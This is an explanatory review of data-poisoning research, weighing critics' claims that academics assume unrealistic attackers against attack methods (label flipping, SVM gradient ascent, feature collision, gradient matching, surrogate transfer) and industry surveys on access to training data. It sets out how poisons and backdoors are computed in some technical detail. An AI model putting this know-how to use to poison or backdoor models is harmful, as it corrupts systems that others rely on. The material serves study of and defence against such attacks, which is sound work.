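# Do real attackers poison training data the way research assumes?

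## What is data poisoning, and what do critics say is wrong with research on it?

Data poisoning means altering a machine-learning model's training data, or the labels on that data, to change how the trained model behaves. It belongs to adversarial machine learning, the study of attacks on systems that learn from data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006, when researchers misled a program that wrote detection signatures for computer worms. Researchers published more than 11,000 papers on adversarial machine learning between 2021 and July 2024.

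Some researchers and security practitioners doubt that this literature describes what attackers do. They think academics favour poisons that an algorithm computes from detailed information about the victim, while real attackers use simple tricks.

### How poison gets into a model

In a spam filter, for example, the training data are past emails, each labelled "spam" or "not spam". Many filters take these labels from users, who press a button to report junk or to move a message out of the junk folder. A training algorithm works out which features of the emails go with which label. It produces the trained model, a set of numbers (its parameters) used to classify new emails. Providers repeat the training as new reports arrive, so the mail that strangers send today can affect the filter next month.

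The simplest spam filters count words. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a filter has learned from 1,000 spam emails and 1,000 legitimate ones, and that the word "invoice" appears in 20 of the spam emails and 80 of the legitimate ones. The word is four times as common in legitimate mail, so the filter treats it as a sign that an email is legitimate. An attacker then sends 100 junk messages that each contain "invoice" and other ordinary business words, and the recipients correctly report them as spam. "Invoice" now appears in 120 of 1,100 spam emails, about 11%, against 8% of the legitimate ones. The filter starts to treat the word as a sign of spam, and genuine invoices become more likely to land in the junk folder. The attacker wrote just under 5% of the training data, a share known as the poisoning rate, and did not change any labels. According to Vassilev and colleagues, researchers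 built an attack of this kind in 2008 by padding spam with long runs of words from legitimate mail.

The poison in the invented example is crude, meaning that the attacker made it by a simple rule, without using a model to calculate it. Wrong labels, repeated false text and mass false reports are also crude poisons. An optimized poison is training data that an algorithm computes to have the greatest effect on the trained model. The algorithm usually uses gradients, which give the direction and rate at which a quantity, such as the model's error, changes when its inputs or parameters change slightly. An attacker who can calculate the right gradient can find the small edit to a training example that will do the most harm.

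### What the attacker wants, knows and can change

Security researchers describe an attacker with a threat model, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and capability.

Antonio Emanuele Cinà and Maura Pintor defined three main goals of poisoning in a 2022 talk, published in Biggio, Carlini and colleagues' seminar report, *Security of Machine Learning*. Indiscriminate poisoning lowers the model's overall accuracy until its users stop trusting it, as in the invoice example. Targeted poisoning causes errors only on chosen inputs. For example, a business might want a rival's newsletter to go to junk. Backdoor poisoning teaches the model a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A spammer could plant many harmless emails containing an odd phrase so that the filter learns to treat the phrase as a sign of "not spam", and later put the phrase into a scam.

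The attacker's goal affects how hard the attack is to carry out and to notice. A general fall in accuracy usually shows up in the performance figures that operators already watch, but a single targeted error may not. For a backdoor, the attacker must alter the training data and later put the trigger in an input.

An attacker's assumed knowledge ranges from white-box to black-box. White-box attackers know the model's internals and, under the strictest definition, also its training data. Black-box attackers at most see the model's outputs. Researchers call cases in between gray-box. An attacker who cannot inspect the victim's model may train a surrogate, or stand-in, compute a poison against it, and hope that the poison also works on the real model. Even a simple attack can assume extensive knowledge. In 2008, researchers poisoned a spam filter by padding spam with ordinary words, but assumed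 that the attacker knew the filter's algorithm, features and training data.

An attacker's capability is what they can change and how much of it. The poisoning rate is one limit, and control over labels is another. In malware detection, for example, anyone can submit a file to a public scanning service, but antivirus programs decide its label. Vassilev and colleagues consider it realistic to assume an attacker who can supply examples but not choose their labels.

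### Poisoning, evasion and retrieval manipulation

Much of the evidence in this dispute concerns evasion or retrieval manipulation rather than poisoning. In evasion, the attacker changes an input to an already trained model so that the model gets it wrong. For example, a spammer might misspell the name of a drug to get past a filter, which leaves the training data unchanged. In retrieval manipulation, the attacker plants content that an AI system looks up when it answers. For example, a fraudster can put up a web page praising their company, which an assistant may find when it checks whether the company is genuine. The page changes the answer without changing the model, so the answer can recover once the page is gone.

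An evader attacks a finished system and can often try again within minutes, while a poisoner has to get material into the training set, wait for the next round of training, and hope that the material survives filtering and has some effect among everyone else's data. Vassilev and colleagues consider poisoning difficult to carry out in the real world because it requires some control over training. In the real cases they list, the attacked systems kept updating on new data from outside.

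Studying spammers who evade filters can therefore reveal a lot about attackers' habits and budgets, but it cannot show directly what the same people would do with access to training data. The goals in the two cases may well be the same, since a spammer who plants a backdoor also wants spam delivered. But the obstacles differ, and a trick that takes little effort against a finished model may have no easy equivalent in training.

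### The criticism in three parts

Critics of poisoning research make three claims, and any of them could be true without the others.

One criticism is that researchers assume attackers know too much. To compute a gradient for a spam filter, an attacker needs the filter's parameters or a good surrogate model, and providers keep the parameters secret. Vassilev and colleagues call such white-box assumptions "very strong". But secrecy gives the provider little protection if a poison computed on the attacker's own surrogate works nearly as well on the real filter.

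Critics also say researchers assume that attackers control too much of the training data. Some published attacks do need a large share of it. An attacker who wants to ruin a whole model by flipping labels may have to supply a large percentage of the training set, and so does a targeted attack named StingRay. The objection is weaker for models trained on text and images from the open web. Vassilev and colleagues point out that publishers often distribute such datasets as lists of web addresses, and that an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content.

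Critics' remaining claim is that researchers study methods attackers have no reason to use. This could be true even of an attacker with full knowledge and plenty of access. An attacker who can shift a filter with a few hundred false reports, for example, doesn't need to compute poisoned examples. The claim is weakest where crude methods fail, for instance because someone vets the data or the attacker can insert only a few examples.

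It is also in some tension with the complaint about data. Label flipping is a crude method that can require poisoning a large share of the training set, and optimization is one way to get more effect from each poisoned example. If attackers control very little data, they have, if anything, more reason to want effective poisons. Experiments are needed to determine whether optimization reduces the amount of data required by enough to justify the effort.

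Most of the criticism addresses attacks on machine learning in general. Cinà and Pintor criticized poisoning research in particular, concluding that state-of-the-art work rests on "unrealistic assumptions" or does not scale to real production systems. Their conclusion supports the complaints about knowledge and data more than the one about motive. Cinà also worked in the field, and had co-written two surveys of poisoning research that year.

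### Where the criticism came from

The argument developed in research on evasion. In *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018) examined papers on defences against adversarial examples, inputs that an attacker designs to make a model err, and found that well over fifty used much the same rules. The attacker receives a randomly drawn input, usually an image, and may make only small changes, with a limit meant to approximate what a person would not notice. Gilmer and colleagues called these setups "abstract, toy games" with no tie to a specific security concern. They wanted researchers to state the attacker's goal, knowledge and available actions, and who moves first, and to name at least one real system where those assumptions make sense.

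Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling case in which an attacker needed the change to be undetectable. For example, people who illegally stream a pay-per-view boxing match crop the picture or film a television screen, and their viewers tolerate the visible changes. The paper's best-known example is the stop sign. Other researchers had shown that carefully designed changes to a sign could make an image classifier misread it, and had presented this as a danger to self-driving cars. Gilmer and colleagues replied that a vandal could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works every time.

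The stop sign example is the simplest version of the complaint about motive, but applying it to poisoning requires further argument. Gilmer and colleagues mentioned training set poisoning only in passing, as a separate problem. They also exempted from their criticism some older work on spam, malware and network intrusion, the security applications where poisoning research began.

Modern Descartes' *An Adversarial Adversarial Paper Review Review* (2018), a blog essay on the paper, advised anyone protecting a system to worry about internet trolls "trying all sorts of stupid things" before worrying about a sophisticated adversary.

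Hyrum Anderson, then at Microsoft, made the complaint in a February 2021 talk at Enigma, a security conference run by the computing association USENIX. The abstract of *The Practical Divide between Adversarial ML Research and Security Practice* contrasts more than 2,300 papers from six years with a survey in which almost 90% of organizations said they were not equipped to protect their models. Anderson wrote that academic tools often did not translate to business needs. The talk drew on a red-team exercise, an authorized mock attack, against Microsoft systems that relied on machine learning. The main lesson was that access control and permissions remained the most important protection. Anderson was discussing machine-learning security in general. If the lesson also holds for training data, the most important protection is control over who can write to the dataset, and an intruder who steals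 that permission may not need a sophisticated poisoning method.

The slogan of the dispute, "Real attackers guess", dates from July 2022, when 24 people, five of them from companies, met for a week at Dagstuhl, a computer-science centre in Germany, to discuss the security of machine learning. Kathrin Grosse, a researcher at the University of Cagliari, opened with a survey of practitioners, and the discussion turned to whether the field's work mattered outside universities. Some of the attendees from industry kept repeating the remark, which appears in the conference slides of Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, a paper that grew out of the seminar. The remark is some evidence, because it reflects the experience of people who deal with attacks at work, but it came without data. The slides end with "We cannot prove it (yet)" on the question of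 whether real attackers compute gradients.

One of the seminar's working groups asked why researchers test their attacks on standard image collections, some of them decades old, instead of on systems in use. According to Biggio and colleagues, the group attributed this mostly to incentives. Companies keep their systems closed. Testing without permission invites legal trouble, and getting permission can take months. Once a company patches the flaw, other researchers cannot reproduce the result or improve on it, so the paper attracts few citations.

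Another group, which included Nicholas Carlini of Google and David Freeman of Facebook, considered the resources an attack requires. They argued that, in practice, whether an attacker with black-box access can succeed within a deadline or a budget matters more than whether one with unlimited time and full access to the model can. They settled on the number of queries to the model as the most widely useful measure. This measure suits evasion but fits poisoning badly, because a poisoner may use most of their resources to get data into the training set, which can be done without querying the model.

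Defenders of worst-case research respond that security should not depend on attackers staying ignorant or unambitious. This research assumes a highly knowledgeable and skilled attacker to find how much damage is possible, and Vassilev and colleagues give this as the main reason for studying white-box attacks. Defenders can also argue that attackers improve, and that past crude attacks are a poor guide to what a capable adversary would do.

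## How are optimized poisons made, and what must the attacker know?

An attacker who wants to compute a poison chooses some of the training data, but has to predict what model the victim's algorithm will produce. Researchers have found several ways to make this prediction or avoid it. These methods require the attacker to know different things, so the complaint that researchers assume too much applies to some more than others.

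### The two-level problem

Researchers write the attacker's task as one optimization problem inside another, and call it bilevel optimization. Let D be the clean training data, P the poisons and θ the model's parameters. L is the error that training reduces, and G is a score for how well the trained model serves the attacker. The problem is:

> Choose P to maximize G(θ(P)), where θ(P) is the θ that minimizes L(D ∪ P, θ).

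The second half is ordinary training. The victim, who does not know about the poisons, looks for the parameters that best fit the clean data and the poisons (D ∪ P). In the first half, the attacker searches for the poisons that make the trained model most useful to them. If the attacker wants to ruin the model, G is the model's error on clean test data. In a targeted attack, G measures how strongly the model gives the chosen input the wrong label. The attacker must keep P within limits, such as how many examples they can add and how odd those examples may look.

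*Wild Patterns Reloaded* (Cinà, Grosse and colleagues, 2022) reviews more than 100 papers on poisoning and writes indiscriminate, targeted and backdoor attacks as versions of this one problem. To solve it, an attacker has to find out the victim's data, D. The attacker also needs the victim's learning algorithm and the model's architecture (the type and arrangement of its parts), because L and θ depend on them, and may need one exact input, because G may depend on it. If the attacker gets any of these wrong, the poison is optimized for conditions that differ from the victim's.

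*Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, a 2025 survey, describes a loop in which the attacker trains a model on the current poisons until its error levels off, adjusts the poisons, and trains again. Followed literally, this procedure requires a training run for every adjustment.

### An example with one number

Suppose a classifier assigns each number to class A or class B, whichever has the nearer mean. Class A has 100 training points with a mean of 0. Class B has a mean of 10, so the boundary lies at 5. The attacker wants the classifier to assign 5.3, which now falls in class B, to class A. They can add points labelled A, and class B's mean stays fixed.

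Training here is simple enough that the attacker can predict its result with one line of arithmetic. If they add k points at position x, class A's mean becomes kx / (100 + k), and the boundary moves to the midpoint between that mean and 10.

A crude attacker takes a typical class B value, 10, and labels it A. Five such points raise class A's mean to 0.48 and move the boundary to 5.24, which is not enough. Seven points move it to 5.33, and the attack succeeds.

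An attacker who optimizes works out how moving a poison shifts the boundary. In this example, each unit a poison moves to the right shifts the boundary right by the same amount, so the best position is as far right as the victim will accept. If the attacker knows that the victim's filter accepts A-points up to 15, they can place five points at 15, which moves the boundary to 5.36. Knowing the filter's limit lets the attacker succeed with five poisons instead of seven.

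The attacker's knowledge has to be correct, though. If the attacker overestimates the limit and places the points at 20, the filter removes all of them. If class A really has 130 points, five poisons at 15 move the boundary only to 5.28. An attacker who can add twenty points doesn't need to know any of this, because twenty points at 10 succeed in either case.

### Flipping labels

The usual crude alternative to optimized poisons is wrong labels. *Support Vector Machines under Adversarial Label Contamination* (Xiao, Biggio and colleagues, 2022) described some ways to introduce them. A spammer can open an account protected by a shared spam filter and mislabel the mail that arrives there. Some services ask users to confirm the system's classifications, as one online detector of malicious PDF files did, and then learn from the answers. An attacker who flips whatever labels they can reach doesn't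 need a model, a copy of the data or any computation.

Choosing the best labels to flip is much harder. With 100 training examples and ten flips, there are about 17 trillion possible choices, and the attacker has to train a model to test each one. Xiao and colleagues pointed out that the problem is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case quickly, so they used shortcuts. In one, the attacker treats each label as a number that can fall between the two classes, follows the gradient, and converts the results back into ordinary labels.

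For these shortcuts, Xiao and colleagues assumed an attacker with perfect knowledge of the system and its training data, and left less informed attackers to future work. An attacker can flip labels without this knowledge but needs it to optimize the choice of which labels to flip, so a flipped label can be either a crude or an optimized poison.

### Moving a poison against a support vector machine

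In *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012), the attacker optimizes the content of a poison as well as giving it a false label. A support vector machine (SVM) is a classifier that separates two classes with the widest gap it can. Only the training examples near the boundary, or on the wrong side of it, determine its position.

The attacker starts with a mislabelled example, such as a picture of a handwritten 7 labelled "1". They add it to the training data, train the SVM and measure its error on a separate sample. They then calculate which small change to the picture's pixels would raise that error fastest, make the change, update the SVM and repeat until the error stops rising. This procedure is called gradient ascent.

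The gradient is hard to calculate because the attacker must know how the trained model will respond to a change in one training example. A trained SVM satisfies a known set of equations, which must still hold after the poisoned example changes slightly. Biggio and colleagues used these equations to calculate how the boundary would shift, without training a new model for each change. The calculation is valid only for tiny steps, since a larger one may change which examples determine the boundary.

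For an SVM with a straight boundary, the attack behaves much like the example with one number. The error can keep rising as the poison moves further from the real data, so Biggio and colleagues had to limit how far the poison could move. In a test on artificial data, it ended up in a corner of the permitted region.

They also tested the attack on pairs of handwritten digits, using 100 training images at a time. In the runs they showed in detail, a single poisoned image raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. Results varied widely between runs, however, and such a small training set helps the attacker because one image makes up about 1% of it.

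Biggio and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew both the learning algorithm and the training data. They called the second "generally, an unrealistic assumption", but argued that the attacker could use a similar dataset instead, and that assuming full knowledge shows the worst case. They also acknowledged that the attacker must control the poison's label, which a spammer can't do if the recipients label the mail, and must turn the computed numbers back into a real object. This is easy for images, where the numbers are pixels, but for spam someone has to write an email with the right properties.

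### The cost of attacking neural networks

The same approach takes far more memory and computing time for neural networks, because they have far more parameters. To find out how the trained parameters respond to a poison, the attacker needs a table of second derivatives, called the Hessian, which records how the gradient for each parameter changes when any parameter changes. Cinà and colleagues note that memory use grows with the square of the number of parameters, and computing time with the cube. For a network with ten million parameters, the table would have 100 trillion entries.

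*Towards Poisoning of Deep Learning Algorithms with Back-gradient Optimization* (2017) introduced an approximation in which the attacker runs a limited number of training steps and then traces the poison's influence backwards through them. According to the survey *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (2020), the 2017 experiments applied this only to a single-layer network.

A 2020 method called MetaPoison extended the idea to realistic networks by tracing only a couple of training steps in each of 24 models at different stages of training. Geiping, Fowl and colleagues (2020) calculated in *Witches' Brew* that this takes as much computation as 8,893 passes through the training data. They trained their victim models with 40 passes, so an attacker using MetaPoison would do more than 200 times as much computation as the victim.

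### Feature collision

In *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (2018), Shafahi, Huang and colleagues avoided most of this computation by attacking victims who do very little training. Developers often download a network that someone else has trained on a large image collection, keep almost all of it fixed, and train only the last layer for their own task. The fixed part, called the feature extractor, converts an image into a list of numbers, and the last layer classifies the image from those numbers alone.

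Suppose the attacker wants the finished model to mistake one particular photo of a fish for a dog. They start with an ordinary photo of a dog and look for an altered version, x, that minimizes:

> ‖f(x) − f(t)‖² + β‖x − b‖²

Here t is the fish photo, b is the original dog photo, f is the feature extractor, and ‖…‖² is the squared distance between two lists of numbers. The left-hand term is small when the altered photo has nearly the same features as the fish. The right-hand term is small when the altered photo still looks like the original dog photo, and β sets the balance. The attacker alternates between adjusting the pixels to bring the features closer to the fish's and moving them part of the way back towards the dog photo.

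The attacker then leaves the photo somewhere the victim may collect it, such as a public web page. Whoever labels it sees a dog and correctly writes "dog", so the attacker doesn't need to control the labels. Researchers call this a clean-label attack. During training, the boundary shifts to put the altered photo among the dogs. The fish has almost the same features, so the model classifies it as a dog too.

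Shafahi and colleagues ran this experiment 1,099 times, with a different target each time and one poison among 1,801 training images. The attack worked every time, and the model's overall accuracy fell by only 0.2 percentage points on average. But the conditions suited the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 adjustable weights, more than the number of training images, so the model could fit every image, including the poison. Shafahi and colleagues warned that attackers could not generally expect a 100% success rate.

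For this method, the attacker needs the exact target image and the exact feature extractor, including its parameters, but not the victim's training data. Shafahi and colleagues considered it reasonable to assume that the attacker knows the extractor, because many developers use the same few public networks. The attack took little computation because the attacker adjusted a single image at most 1,000 times and did not have to simulate the victim's training.

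The method works much less well if the victim retrains the whole network. In one test, the poison was a photo of a frog for which the network computed the features of an airplane. Retraining changed the earlier layers until the photo had the features of a frog again, while the target airplane kept the features of an airplane. Shafahi and colleagues then used about 50 poisons instead of one, and overlaid each with a faint copy of the target. This succeeded about 60% of the time in making the model mistake a bird for a dog. Even in these tests, the victim's training started from parameters that the attacker already had.

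### Gradient matching

A victim who trains a network from random starting parameters has no fixed feature extractor to attack. When Geiping and colleagues tried feature collision on an 18-layer network trained this way, it succeeded in about 1% of cases.

Their own method relies on how neural networks learn, which is through many small steps. The gradient of the error on some of the training examples gives the direction of each step. If the attacker inserted the target image with the wrong label, its gradient would push the parameters towards the desired mistake, but someone checking the data might notice the label. The attacker therefore alters ordinary, correctly labelled images until their gradients push the parameters in the same direction.

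Let g be the gradient that the mislabelled target would produce, and h the combined gradient of the poisons. The attacker minimizes:

> 1 − (g · h) / (‖g‖ ‖h‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. It equals 1 when they point the same way, which makes the whole expression 0.

The attacker starts with a network trained on clean data. They select images from the class they want the model to assign to the target, and add faint random noise. They then calculate the gradients, adjust the noise to improve the match, and trim any change that exceeds a set limit, which was often 8 or 16 on a brightness scale that runs to 255. After 250 rounds they start again with new noise, and after eight attempts they keep the best set of poisons.

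The attacker also has to guess something about how the victim trains the model. Many developers randomly shift, crop and mirror their training images, which can disrupt carefully computed noise. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photos, the attack succeeded 33% of the time when the victim did this and the attacker had not prepared for it. The success rate was 91% when the attacker applied similar random changes while computing the poisons. The attacker needed to know what kind of changes to expect, but not the exact changes the victim would make to each image.

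The method also assumes that the gradients stay aligned throughout training. The attacker matches them at one set of parameters, but the victim's parameters change at every step. Geiping and colleagues proved that if the gradients stay aligned and the training steps are small enough, each step also moves the model towards the attacker's goal. They could not guarantee that the alignment would last, but it did in a training run they measured.

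Gradient matching needs far less computation than MetaPoison because the attacker works only with the poisoned images and can use a single network downloaded from the internet. Geiping and colleagues poisoned ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photos, with less than four hours of computing on one graphics processor. They estimated that MetaPoison would take more than 500 days on the same hardware. Computing time is therefore a weak reason to doubt that this kind of attack is practical, although the attacker still needs expertise and a way to get the images into the victim's dataset.

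Geiping and colleagues assumed that the attacker knew the network's architecture, but not its starting parameters or the order in which it would process the images. In principle, the attacker doesn't need the full training set either. In the main ImageNet tests, however, the downloaded network had been trained on the same collection that the victim used, so the researchers also trained the attacker's network on one random part of the data and the victim's on another. The attack succeeded in 80% of runs when they removed half of the data, and in 60% when they removed 70%. These are rough estimates because each comes from only five runs.

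The table compares what the attacker needs for each method.

| Method | Victim's training data | Victim's model | Exact target | Control of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random label flips | Not needed | Not needed | Not needed | Needed |
| Gradient ascent on an SVM | Full set, or a similar sample | Learning algorithm | Not needed | Needed |
| Feature collision | Not needed | Exact feature extractor | Needed | Not needed |
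| Gradient matching | The images to be poisoned, and a network trained on similar data | Architecture, or a good guess | Needed | Not needed |

Biggio and colleagues identified the need to control labels as an important practical limitation. Feature collision and gradient matching remove that need, but the attacker must know exactly which input they want the model to get wrong.

### Replacing knowledge with a surrogate

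An attacker who lacks the victim's data or model can compute the poison against a surrogate, a model that stands in for the victim's. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2018), in *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?*, studied an attacker who knows which features the victim uses, but not the training data, the type of classifier or the parameters. This attacker cannot query the victim's model and trains the surrogate on data from a similar source. If the poison also works on the victim's model, researchers say it transfers.

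Demontis and colleagues tested indiscriminate poisoning and evasion on handwritten digits, Android malware and faces. They found that an attack transfers better when the victim's error responds strongly to small changes in the input, when the gradients of the surrogate and the victim point in similar directions, and when the surrogate's error changes smoothly and doesn't depend much on the particular data used to train it. A complex surrogate often has an irregular error surface, so the attacker may find a weakness that exists only in that model. Simpler models therefore tend to make better surrogates, and the attacker doesn't need to reproduce a complicated victim in detail.

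Feature collision is more sensitive to wrong guesses about the model. *Transferable Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Nets* (2019) describes it as reliable when the attacker knows the model, but identifies an unknown feature extractor as an obstacle. Two networks can convert the same photo into quite different lists of numbers, so a poison that matches the target in one may be far from it in the other. One remedy is to compute the poison against several networks at once.

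Geiping and colleagues used the same remedy for gradient matching. In a benchmark with 100 trials, poisons computed on the ResNet-18 architecture succeeded 45% of the time against other ResNet-18 networks, 36% against MobileNet-V2, and only 8% against VGG11, a less similar design. When the researchers computed the poisons against six networks, two of each type, the success rate on VGG11 rose to 35%. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know the victim's exact architecture, as long as they can narrow it down to a few candidates.

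They also tried the attack on Google's Cloud AutoML, a commercial service that trains a model on a customer's data without revealing how. They uploaded a poisoned copy of ImageNet and had the service train a model on it five times. The attacker's chosen label was the model's top prediction once and among its top five every time. To get this result, they had to allow more visible changes to the images than in their other tests. They had also trained their surrogate on ImageNet, so they knew the training data even though they didn't know the model. The test covered only one target. It suggests that attacking an unknown commercial system is possible but unreliable.

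An attacker can test the poison on their own models, as these researchers did, but can't find out whether it works on the real system until the victim has trained that system. Keeping the model secret therefore gives the victim some protection.

### What "Wild Patterns Reloaded" criticizes

Biggio and Demontis, who helped develop these attacks, also co-wrote *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, which criticizes such attacks in a subsection titled "Unrealistic Threat Models". One complaint is that some attacks require control of nearly the whole training set. Another is that some attacks are tested on the same images the poisons were computed for, and the survey names the feature-collision and gradient-matching papers as examples. Biggio's SVM attack, by contrast, used one sample to compute the poison and another to measure the damage.

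Cinà and colleagues argue that such an attack may fail if the target changes even slightly. An attacker who wants to fool a camera cannot know what the lighting or angle will be. Geiping and colleagues' hypothetical attacker, who wants a security system to classify a particular piece of luggage as safe, has the same problem because the image of the bag depends on how it lies in front of the camera. The objection is weaker if the attacker supplies the target in digital form. For example, someone who wants a malware detector to approve a particular file can submit the exact file for which they computed the poison.

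An attacker who is unsure of the target could prepare for several versions of it, but the attack would be less likely to succeed on each one. When Geiping and colleagues kept the number of poisons fixed, the success rate for each target fell from 90% with one target to 65% with two and 36% with four. Those targets were unrelated photos, so the drop might be smaller for several pictures of the same bag.

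Cinà and colleagues also argue that the full two-level problem takes too much computation to solve for modern networks, while shortcuts such as feature collision fail when the victim retrains the feature extractor. They ask for faster ways to compute optimized poisons, and suggest borrowing techniques from research on tuning the settings of learning algorithms, which involves a similar two-level problem. They also want researchers to assume the attacker has less knowledge and less data, and to test attacks on real applications whose defenders respond.

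Most of the same researchers wrote a shorter companion article, *Machine Learning Security against Data Poisoning* (2022), which is more favourable to crude methods. It describes a backdoor attack in which the attacker adds a yellow sticker to some training images and gives those images a false label. The attacker needs almost no knowledge of the model, and the article calls such simple attacks practical for people who are short of time or resources. However, a person or a program checking the data can spot the repeated sticker. An attacker can instead compute an invisible trigger that differs from image to image, but this requires solving an optimization problem that takes a lot of computation.

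Despite these criticisms, Cinà and colleagues value unrealistic threat models because designers can use them to test a system under worst-case conditions. If a defence withstands an attacker who knows the data, the model and the target, it should also withstand one who has the same access but knows less. This reasoning doesn't show how likely an attack is, and according to the survey, how well these attacks work against real production systems is unknown.

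A failed attack is also weaker evidence of safety than it may appear. Gradient ascent finds a poison that small changes cannot improve, but a quite different poison might do more damage. Shortcuts that only approximate the two-level problem can also miss more damaging poisons. Even a test with a very knowledgeable attacker therefore gives only a lower bound on the worst-case damage.

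## What do surveys of companies show about access to training data and past attacks?

An attacker who has computed a good poison still has to get it into the victim's training data. Whether they can depends on how companies collect and guard that data. Researchers have asked the people who build the models about this, and researchers and a compliance firm have also asked whether attacks have already happened. The share of respondents who reported poisoning was 1.4% in one survey and 26% in another.

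### Who can reach the training data

For *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who work on AI systems in industry. They recruited between April and July 2023 through LinkedIn, other social media and Slack groups, and turned away people who only used tools such as ChatGPT. About a third of the respondents worked at companies with fewer than 50 employees, and just over a quarter at companies with more than 1,000. Each respondent answered the questions about data for a single AI project.

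Of the 271 respondents, 71.6% said that third parties could not access their training data, and 6.6% said that it was publicly accessible. About a fifth gave no answer. Among those who did, roughly one in twelve had publicly accessible training data. A backdoor attacker also needs access to the finished model's inputs, and only 4.7% of respondents gave outsiders access to both the training data and the inputs.

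Respondents could say that their data was accessible to third parties, under access control, or not accessible at all, and the 71.6% appears to combine the last two answers. The figure therefore measures how often companies keep out strangers, but employees or contractors with a login may still have access, and so may an intruder who steals one of their passwords. Grosse and colleagues also point out that respondents can report only the routes they know about, so real exposure may be higher.

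*Machine Learning Security in Industry* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2022), an earlier survey by most of the same researchers, described poisoning to 139 practitioners and asked whether it was relevant to their work and why. The most common reason for considering it irrelevant, given in 14 replies, was that outsiders could not reach the data. One respondent's company, for example, trained its models on its own clinical studies. In eight replies, respondents doubted that any attacker would be motivated to try. Others took the threat seriously. One, whose company used AI for security, called tampered training data one of the best ways to get past the system.

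### Indirect routes

A company can restrict access to its training dataset and still include public material that an attacker could tamper with before the company collects it. Among respondents in the 2023 survey whose training data was inaccessible, 47.1% used no data from public sources such as the internet. But at least 42% took 1% or more of their data from public sources, and 17% took more than half.

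Grosse and colleagues found that companies tended to use a smaller share of public training data when the respondent had worked with AI for longer or the company was further along in putting models to use. Both correlations were weak (−0.23 and −0.24). Experience in security made no measurable difference.

An attacker can also reach companies indirectly, without having access to them, by poisoning a model that they later fine-tune, meaning that they train it further on their own data. Among respondents, 48.1% fine-tuned a model that someone else had trained, and only 24.3% used no third-party models.

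So much fine-tuning makes feature collision more plausible. However, that attack usually requires most of the borrowed network to stay fixed, and Grosse and colleagues did not ask how many respondents kept it fixed.

### How much of the data an outsider could change

Grosse and colleagues tested the complaint that researchers assume attackers can alter too much of the training data. They compared the poisoning rates that Cinà and colleagues had collected in *Wild Patterns Reloaded* with the share of training data that survey respondents took from public sources, which they used as a measure of how much an outsider could alter. In 13 of 16 papers on poisoning that lowers a model's overall accuracy, the attacks altered between 10% and 30% of the training data. In the other three, they altered more.

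| Share of training data | Poisoning papers that altered this share | Backdoor papers that altered this share | Respondents who took this share from public sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 30.3% |
| Under 10% | 1 | 12 | 20.4% |
| 10–30% | 13 | 20 | Under 10.7% (estimate) |
| Over 30% | 3 | 0 | Under 30.3% (estimate) |

The one poisoning paper in the "under 10%" row was added to Cinà and colleagues' 16. Ten of the 32 backdoor papers cover attacks without a trigger, which aim at a few chosen inputs. Another 20.7% of respondents did not answer the question.

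Respondents tended to use either a lot of public data or none, so the range that most researchers had studied was the least common in practice. The questionnaire may exaggerate this pattern because its answer options skipped from "10%–15%" to "25%–50%", leaving no correct option for a company that took 20% of its data from public sources. This gap is also why two of the figures are estimates.

More importantly, the share of public data is only an upper limit on how much an outsider could change. Suppose a company takes half of its training data from the web, and an attacker controls one in every thousand pages it collects. The poisoning rate is then 0.05%, although the company belongs in the table's bottom row. To alter 30% of the company's data, the attacker would have to control most of those pages.

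The survey therefore supports the complaint about data, at least for attacks meant to ruin a whole model. The complaint is much weaker for targeted attacks, since some, such as feature collision, can work with a single poisoned image.

Grosse and colleagues also considered an attack that needs 5% of the training data, and gave two figures for the share of respondents' models it could affect. The lower figure, 20.4%, counts the models in the "under 10%" row, which includes 5%. The higher figure, 40.6%, counts the models for which an outsider could supply at least 5% of the data. The higher figure makes more sense as a count of vulnerable models, because an attacker who can alter half of the data can also alter 5% of it. Some models in the "under 10%" row take only 1% or 2% of their data from public sources, which is too little for the attack. Even 40.6% is too high if the attacker controls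 only some of the public sources.

Grosse and colleagues examined six kinds of attack, including poisoning and backdoors, and for each found at least some respondents whose systems met its basic assumptions. They argued that companies must defend these systems even if only a few match the conditions in academic papers exactly. They also called the usual assumptions "too generous" to the attacker and recommended more work on attacks that alter less than 10% of the data. They suggested that the limited access may help explain why so few AI security incidents have come to light.

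Their conclusion that the threat models apply means only that some attackers could get the necessary access. It leaves open whether anyone has a reason to use it. In the abstract of a talk, *From practical machine learning security to incident reporting*, Grosse (2025) again criticized research for neglecting how organizations use AI, but also said that attackers were already exploiting weaknesses in real systems.

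The survey describes ordinary companies better than it describes the largest AI developers. More than half of the respondents worked with models that take only 10 to 1,000 input values. A company that trains a language model on text from the open web differs from these companies because strangers wrote most of its training data.

### What companies fear

In an early study of how companies saw these attacks, Kumar, Nyström and colleagues at Microsoft interviewed 28 organizations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives* (2020). At each one, they spoke to a developer of machine-learning models and someone responsible for security, sometimes the same person. They asked which of eleven attacks would affect the organization most. Poisoning came first with ten votes, followed by model theft with six. Backdoored models, listed separately, got four. The published votes add up to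 29, one more than the number of organizations.

The interviewers asked organizations about their fears, and only five of the 28 had a working knowledge of attacks on machine learning. One security analyst said such attacks looked "futuristic" next to phishing emails and malware. According to the paper, 25 of the 28 lacked the right tools to protect their models, so the "almost 90%" in Anderson's talk probably comes from this survey.

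Kumar and colleagues thought poisoning may have ranked so high because of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users taught to post offensive messages. A financial technology company mentioned Tay when explaining its choice. If they are right, the ranking partly reflects publicity about one case.

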